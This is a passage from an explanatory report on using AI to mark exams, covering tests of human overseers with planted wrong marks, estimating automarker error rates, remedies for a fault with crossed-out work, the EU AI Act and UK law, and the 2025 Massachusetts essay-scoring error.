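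Karjus and colleagues propose two versions of a workflow but tested neither. In the first, a program replaces one of the two experts and a human moderator settles large differences. For the 2024 exam, this would have cut the experts' initial readings from about 15,300 to 7,672. But if the student's grade is still the average of two marks, half of any bias in the program goes into the grade. GPT-4.1's bias of 4.68 points would shift the grade by 2.34 points on every essay that did not go to the moderator. The proposal allows for a statistical correction, which the board would have to make before averaging. In the second version, the program marks first and people concentrate on borderline and disputed essays.

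No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes a different division of labour, which the company piloted on mock English GCSEs with 14 schools in England in June and July 2026. The AI ranks the scripts by quality, comparing them with each other without using a mark scheme. Teachers then use the exam board's scheme to mark a sample, the equivalent of six or seven scripts each, without seeing the AI's ranking. The company uses the teachers' marks to convert that ranking into marks on the official scale. If a teacher's mark is very different from the AI's, a senior marker reviews the script and can overrule the AI.

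No More Marking reports that schools had their results within two weeks and that heads of department found the marks accurate. This is the company's own evaluation, and it gives no accuracy figures. A fair test of accuracy would need teachers' marks that were not used to adjust the AI's marks. If the AI ranks a script wrongly and no teacher marks it, the error can go unnoticed. The company planned to repeat the exercise with 50 schools after the October half-term.

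### Seeds for the overseer

A board can test an overseer in much the same way as it tests a marker. For example, it takes an answer with a definitive mark of 6, displays a machine mark of 3, and records whether the overseer changes the mark. Airports test their security staff similarly, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

Biro and colleagues' study of doctors was a test of this type. Goulas and colleagues' experiment was similar, but included only one wrong mark for each teacher. A board would need many more marks per overseer, including some that were too generous, since people may treat generous and harsh errors differently. It could use the automarker's real mistakes on earlier seeds, which would be more realistic than mistakes that staff made up. If overseers normally see the automarker's written reasons, the test answers need to include them too.

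The test should also include correct machine marks, because an overseer can do harm by changing them. Let *c* be the share of wrong marks that the overseer changes, *f* the share of sound marks that the overseer changes, and *p* the true share of wrong marks in live marking. The share of live marks that the overseer changes is then

share changed = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

which the board can rearrange to estimate the true error rate:

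*p* = (share changed − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

Suppose the overseer changes 60% of the wrong marks in the test and 2% of the sound ones, then reviews 1,000 random live marks and changes 49 of them. The estimated error rate, *p*, is (0.049 − 0.02) ÷ (0.60 − 0.02), or 5%. So about 50 of the 1,000 marks were wrong, of which the overseer changed about 30 and missed about 20. The other 19 changes were to sound marks. Without the test, the board would have taken the error rate to be 4.9% and would not have known that about two-fifths of the changes were mistakes.

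The estimate of *p* is only as accurate as the measured catch rate. If the 60% came from 50 wrong marks, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 74%, which alone would put *p* between about 4% and 6.5%. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high and the board will underestimate *p*.

Planting errors also means the overseer meets bad marks more often. If 1,000 live answers have an error rate of 1%, they contain ten bad marks, and adding 50 answers with planted errors raises the share of bad marks to nearly 6%. This may keep the overseer alert, which would be good for candidates, but the measured catch rate would then apply only while the planting continues. The board should therefore plant errors throughout the marking period instead of running one test at the start. When examiners mark blind, they see no machine mark that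 could mislead them, so ordinary seeds are enough.

### Keeping the skill to set definitive marks

All of this depends on senior examiners who can agree what an answer deserves. Today they learn by marking, and most examiners are teachers who take what they learn back to their classrooms. Williamson warns that replacing them with programs could reduce the total expertise in the education system and leave exam boards vulnerable if a program failed during a marking period. Training could replace some of the experience, but schools might give it lower priority than paid marking, and it could lose its funding. It may take years to find out whether this forecast is right, because the first senior examiners to oversee automarkers will have learned to mark without automarkers.

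Blind marking of random samples would still give examiners some practice. A board that needs 1,000 answers marked could give them to five examiners or to 50. Five would each get 200, a reasonable amount of practice, but the board would have few people to promote later. Fifty would get only 20 each. The board might do better to ask for more marking than it needs for its statistics and count the extra cost as training.

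A less visible danger is that senior examiners gradually adopt the automarker's standard. If they see its marks every day, a mark that once looked harsh may begin to look normal. The definitive marks they agree the following summer would then be closer to the automarker's, and it would fail fewer seeds without having improved. To prevent this, the seniors who set definitive marks should not spend the rest of the season reviewing the automarker's marks. The board can also ask them to re-mark seeds from before the automarker was introduced, without showing them the original marks. If their new marks are closer than the originals to the automarker's marks for the same answers, the board should suspect that their standard has shifted.

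### What the law asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Karjus and colleagues take this to mean that EU countries may not fully automate the marking of high-stakes exams without meaningful human control. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also names automation bias as something overseers must remain aware of. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

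Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, but does not require a person to check every mark. Its provision on interpreting the output takes account of the tools available, so an opaque automarker would not automatically break the rule. But awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, because an overseer who knows about the bias may still approve wrong marks.

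In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, that person must be able to learn about it, challenge it and have a human intervene. An A level grade that loses a student a university place would probably have such an effect. The Act does not ban these decisions, so Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker is stricter.

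The UK Act does not set how many marks a person must check. Its test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in taking each decision, so an overseer who reviews 1,000 of 200,000 marks has arguably had no involvement in the other 199,000. An examiner who approves all 200,000 at a glance was involved in every decision, but it would be hard to call that meaningful. A board that deliberately inserted wrong marks could at least show how many of them its examiners had caught.

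## What to do with the marks once seeds deviate

Suppose an automarker has marked 200,000 answers to a short item. It marked 9 of the item's 60 seeds too low by more than the tolerance, and all 9 contain crossed-out work. Results are due in a few weeks, and the board has to decide which marks it can use.

Williamson raises this problem in her Ofqual paper but doesn't settle it. If someone finds a satisfactory explanation for a wrong mark, people might re-mark only the answers it applies to. She asks whether people would have to re-mark every answer if nobody finds one, and the overseer in Morley and Walland's scenario has no explanation.

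### Confirming the deviation and holding the marks

If 5% of seeds normally fail on this item, nine or more of 60 would fail by chance only about 0.3% of the time. The board should therefore hold the item's marks immediately, so that none counts towards a candidate's total. Senior examiners can then re-mark the failed seeds blind while the overseer checks the scans. If the definitive marks turn out to be wrong, the hold will have delayed the item's marks by a day or two.

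The automarker could carry on marking other items, but candidates cross out work throughout an exam paper, so the overseer should check how the automarker marked seeds with crossed-out work on every item. The same fault on ten items would mean about ten times as much re-marking.

Testing companies already have a procedure for human scorers. The Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* (2026) covers state tests for grades 3 to 8, in which hidden seeds made up 5% of each scorer's work. If a scorer did badly on them, the company could cancel that person's scores for the period and have others score the answers again, without first explaining the errors. But when many wrong scores followed the same pattern, supervisors could correct those scores themselves. Re-marking everything from a period is practical for one scorer's work but much less so for 200,000 answers.

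### Finding when the fault began and which answers it affects

The automarker's records show when it marked each seed. In this example, the failures run through the whole marking period. If instead three different seeds with crossed-out work had passed on Monday and all nine failures had come later, the fault would probably have begun after Monday, because an automarker that failed nine in ten such seeds would pass three in a row only once in 1,000 attempts. If the automarker marked no such seed before the first failure, the fault may also have affected earlier exams that the same version marked.

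The overseer also has to look at the seeds that passed. Suppose all nine seeds that failed contain crossed-out work, but only one of the 51 that passed does. If crossing-out had nothing to do with the failures, the chance that all nine would be among the ten seeds with crossed-out work is about one in 1.5 billion. But if 40 of the 60 seeds had contained crossed-out work, the chance of all nine being among them would be nearly 2%. At that rate, an overseer who checked dozens of features could easily find one that all nine failures shared by luck.

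About 12% of the live answers, or 24,000, contain crossed-out work and need to be found. Looking at every scan for three seconds would take about 167 hours. Software could do it faster, but if it missed one in 20 of these answers, it would leave out 1,200.

### Must people re-mark every answer?

If an examiner needs one minute per answer, re-marking the 24,000 answers takes 400 hours and re-marking all 200,000 takes 3,333. Split among 200 examiners, that is two hours each for the 24,000 or nearly 17 hours each for all 200,000.

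Nine of the ten seeds with crossed-out work failed, which suggests that about 21,600 of the 24,000 marks are wrong. Ten seeds give only a rough estimate, and the true share could be little more than half. Even so, re-marking these answers is worth the time.

It is harder to decide what to do with the other 176,000 answers. The 50 seeds without crossed-out work all passed, but up to about 10,200 of these answers could still have wrong marks, at 95% confidence. The board can reduce this uncertainty by having examiners mark a random sample of 300, without seeing the automarker's marks. This takes five hours, and if they find no errors, the upper limit falls to about 1,750. Checking 3,000 answers would take 50 hours and, if they found no errors, would lower the limit to about 175.

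Re-marking all 176,000 would take 2,933 hours. If 1,750 of the marks are wrong, examiners would find one every 100 minutes. They would also make mistakes. In Rhead and colleagues' physics data, 0.6% of examiners' marks on seeds were more than one mark out. At that rate, the examiners would give about 1,060 wrong marks while correcting at most 1,750.

A blind check will often find an ordinary error or two, even when the marking is good. One error in 300 raises the upper limit to about 2,800. The board should decide in advance how many errors it will accept, and check whether each one it finds resembles the known fault.

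The check matters because a convincing explanation can be wrong. For example, the automarker might actually be mishandling words that candidates insert above a line, which often appear alongside crossed-out work. If 5,000 answers have such insertions but nothing crossed out, re-marking the 24,000 would miss them all. A blind check of 300 answers would almost certainly find some. If there were only 500, the check would have a 43% chance of finding none.

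Suppose the nine failed seeds have no apparent feature in common. A failure rate of 9 in 60 suggests about 30,000 wrong marks among the 200,000, though the true number could plausibly be from 14,000 to 53,000. A larger random sample would give a better estimate of the number but would not identify all the wrongly marked answers. If the board has no other way to find them, people have to re-mark every answer.

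A second model might help examiners find the wrong marks. It could mark all 200,000 answers for about $1,000, at half a cent each. If its marks differed from the first model's by more than the tolerance on 30,000 answers, examiners could re-mark those in 500 hours and then blind-check 300 of the rest. The board should first test the second model on the nine failed seeds. If it agreed with the first model on four of them, this method would probably miss nearly half of the wrong marks.

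The answer to Williamson's question is therefore no. The board does not need to know why the automarker mis-marks crossed-out work, provided that the board can find the wrong marks in some other way and a blind check of the remaining answers supports the result. An explanation is still often the easiest way to find out which answers to re-mark, which the board does need to know.

### Comparing the remedies

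Re-marking by people is not the only possible remedy for the 24,000 answers.

| Remedy | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| People re-mark the 24,000 | 400 hours | People mark some candidates' answers and a program marks others' |
| Another model re-marks the 24,000 | About $120 | It may have the same fault or a different standard |
| The board adds the same amount to all 200,000 marks | Almost nothing | Most of the benefit goes to candidates who lost nothing |
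| The board releases the marks and makes it easier to ask for a review | Depends on the number of requests | It helps only those who ask |

Another model would have to qualify on new seed scripts that contain crossed-out work before it re-marked any answers. Different models often make the same mistakes, as Corsi and colleagues found with psychology assignments. In England, replacing one model's mark with another's would also leave the board without the human judgement that Ofqual requires.

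A uniform correction has the same limits as a lower grade boundary. If each of the 21,600 candidates lost two marks, the average loss across all 200,000 is about 0.2 marks. Adding 0.2 to every mark would leave those candidates 1.8 marks short. Adding two marks to the 24,000 answers with crossed-out work would be fairer, but it would give 2,400 candidates two marks they had not earned. Real losses would also vary from answer to answer.

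Review on request corrects only the marks that someone asks to have reviewed. By KSAT's figures, the Texas rescoring requests in spring 2026 equalled about 2% of the more than 3.2 million students who took the reading tests. If 2% of the 21,600 candidates in the example asked for a review, about 430 would get their marks corrected. Schools would probably do better than chance at choosing which marks to query, especially if the board told them about the fault.

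The Texas districts took very different approaches to rescoring. KSAT reports that Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City sent in 597 tests, of which 144 got a new score. Northside used a statistical model to pick schools and sent 60 tests from one of them, and three students moved up a performance level. North East sent none, after concluding that rescoring would not improve its scores or school ratings. A student's chance of a review therefore depended partly on how the district saw its own interests. A board that already knows which answers are at risk should check them itself rather than leave candidates to find the errors.

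### Marking some candidates by people and others by machine

Re-marking only some answers raises Williamson's objection that people and programs apply slightly different criteria. If examiners are 0.2 marks more generous than the automarker on ordinary answers, the 24,000 candidates would gain 0.2 marks over the rest because they crossed something out. Some examiners are already more generous than others, but which examiner a candidate gets is largely a matter of chance. Here the difference would depend on how a candidate writes, and candidates who type their answers would never benefit.

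Some of the other 176,000 might also feel they had got a worse service. Williamson notes that students currently have a legitimate expectation that experts will mark their work.

But leaving the marks alone would be much less fair. A candidate who has lost two marks to a known fault is ten times further from the right mark than one who misses out on 0.2. Having people mark the answers that a program handles badly can make marking more equal. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the state's engine did not perform well on low-confidence answers, which supported passing them to people.

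The board can also measure the difference between the examiners' and the automarker's standards, because each of the 300 answers in the blind check has a mark from both. If the differences between the two marks have a standard deviation of 1 mark, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.06 marks. A gap of 0.2 marks would be clearly detectable, and the board could allow for it when adding up the re-marked candidates' totals. A large gap would be a good reason for people to mark everything.

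Promising that no mark will go down would create another inequality. If the first and second marks are both fair on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 mark, the higher of the two is 0.56 marks too high on average. The examiner's mark should therefore stand whether it is higher or lower. This rule is easier to defend if the board withheld the original marks, because no candidate has seen them.

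### Testing the repair

The board might rewrite the prompt to tell the automarker how to treat crossed-out work. Staff can use the nine failed seeds to write the new prompt but not to test it. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired automarker fails on fewer than 5% of answers with crossed-out work, the board needs it to pass 59 fresh seeds of this kind without a failure. Senior examiners would need to look through about 490 random answers to find that many.

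An automarker whose prompt has changed also needs fresh seeds of other kinds. Some of the seeds with crossed-out work should contain a correct statement that the candidate deleted and replaced with a wrong one. If the automarker now gives credit for the deleted statement, it has gone from marking such work too harshly to marking it too generously.

If examiners have re-marked the 24,000 answers, the board has far more material for a test. It could develop the repair on half of them and test it on the other half. Ordinary examiners' marks are less reliable than definitive ones, but 12,000 of them would give a precise estimate of any remaining harshness.

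Senior examiners who did not write the new prompt should also approve the repaired version. Biranchi Poudyal argues in Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* that a university should reconsider its approval of an AI system when an update changes how the system assesses students. A repair is meant to change how the system marks, so the same argument applies.

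### The Massachusetts errors of 2025

In summer 2025, Massachusetts had to correct the automated scores of about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in its state tests, known as MCAS, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The errors affected 145 districts. The article reports one or two affected students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten per district.

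A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some scores did not match the essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, said that the scores on two essays were off by one and two points. A third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6. The state education department blamed a temporary technical issue, which it said was resolved in early August. Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department also said that the spread of scores in randomly selected batches of essays was reviewed again. That check could reveal a batch with far too many zeros, but it would easily miss a few wrong scores among many right ones.

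Two routine checks were in place. The state showed districts their preliminary results and gave them time to report problems, which is how the error came to light. People also scored 10% of the essays, but accounts of this check differ. *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, a page from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), says that people gave a second score to 10% of essays in grades 3 to 8. The Rhode Island report says that scorers handled the two states' answers in one pool. By its account, the 10% were the essays on which the engine was least confident, and the human score replaced the engine's, so no essay had both scores to compare.

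If people had checked a random 10%, they would have seen about 140 of the 1,400 wrong scores. If they checked only low-confidence essays, they would never have seen an essay the engine confidently scored 0. The Rhode Island account fits better with a teacher finding the problem first, but it doesn't prove that the check missed the problem for this reason.

The Rhode Island Department of Education identifies the engine as Project Essay Grade, from Measurement Incorporated, so World Journal was probably wrong to attribute it to Cambium Assessment. It is a route B system rather than a large language model, and it uses about 850 features of an essay, such as sentence length and spelling errors. The models in use had passed their tests before launch, with a QWK of 0.79 to 0.94 against human scores, but those tests could not have revealed a temporary fault that appeared only later.

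Hidden seeds might have revealed the fault, but the report describes them only for human scorers. If the engine had also marked seeds, numbering 5% of the essays, it would have made 37,500 seed markings. About 70 of these would have gone wrong if the fault struck regardless of an essay's content, and their times would have helped to show when the fault began.

In 2026, for the first time, Massachusetts families could see preliminary results online before the statewide release (Boston 25 News, *New MCAS results show gains in math, declines in English and science*, 2026). This gives more people a chance to notice a wrong score.

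Texas corrected far more scores in 2026, but its scoring engine was not involved. According to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026), about 27,200 students got extra credit on questions that ask for a number, word or phrase, after experts reviewed answers that did not fit neatly into the original rules. The state gave the example of "ferst" for "first". No student's score went down. A board can find every answer affected by a written rule like this by searching for the same wording, whereas the overseer of an opaque automarker first has to discover the pattern in the errors.

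### What a candidate can challenge

For GCSEs and A levels, a school can ask the exam board to review a candidate's marking. The reviewer corrects errors but is not supposed to replace one reasonable mark with another. A candidate whose answer was mismarked because of the crossed-out fault would have a good case, but might not know it unless the board disclosed the fault.

University students have less room to dispute a mark. In England and Wales, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) handles their complaints once they have completed the university's own procedures. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. A student can complain that the university broke its own procedure but not that an essay deserved a higher mark.

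Jim Dickinson argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, October 2026) that AI marking could weaken this protection. The OIA defines academic judgement as a judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential. Dickinson infers that the protection depends on an expert having read the work and formed a view. The OIA can investigate whether one did, because that is a question of fact. A student could therefore ask who or what decided the mark.

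Universities usually say that an academic checks the AI's mark and signs it off. Dickinson argues that a first mark tends to become the default, and that the university saves time only if the academic does not fully redo the thinking, in which case the mark is no longer the academic's judgement.

Other guidance assumes that academic judgement is still protected from challenge when AI assists with marking. A set of principles in Times Higher Education allows no such challenges and holds the human assessor responsible for every mark. But making an academic responsible for a mark does not show that they read the work.

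No one has yet won a case with Dickinson's argument. The OIA has published a case in which an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to believe the marker's account over an AI-detection tool. Dickinson argues that a marker who had openly used AI could not give the same account. The argument is strongest where an academic approves the AI's marks at a glance, and much weaker where the academic marks the work before seeing the AI's mark.

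The OIA does not handle GCSE or A level appeals, but seed records could help those candidates in a similar way. Someone who lost marks because of the crossed-out fault could point out that the automarker had failed nine of the ten seeds with crossed-out work, and ask whether a person had marked their answer since. They would not have to argue about what the answer deserved.
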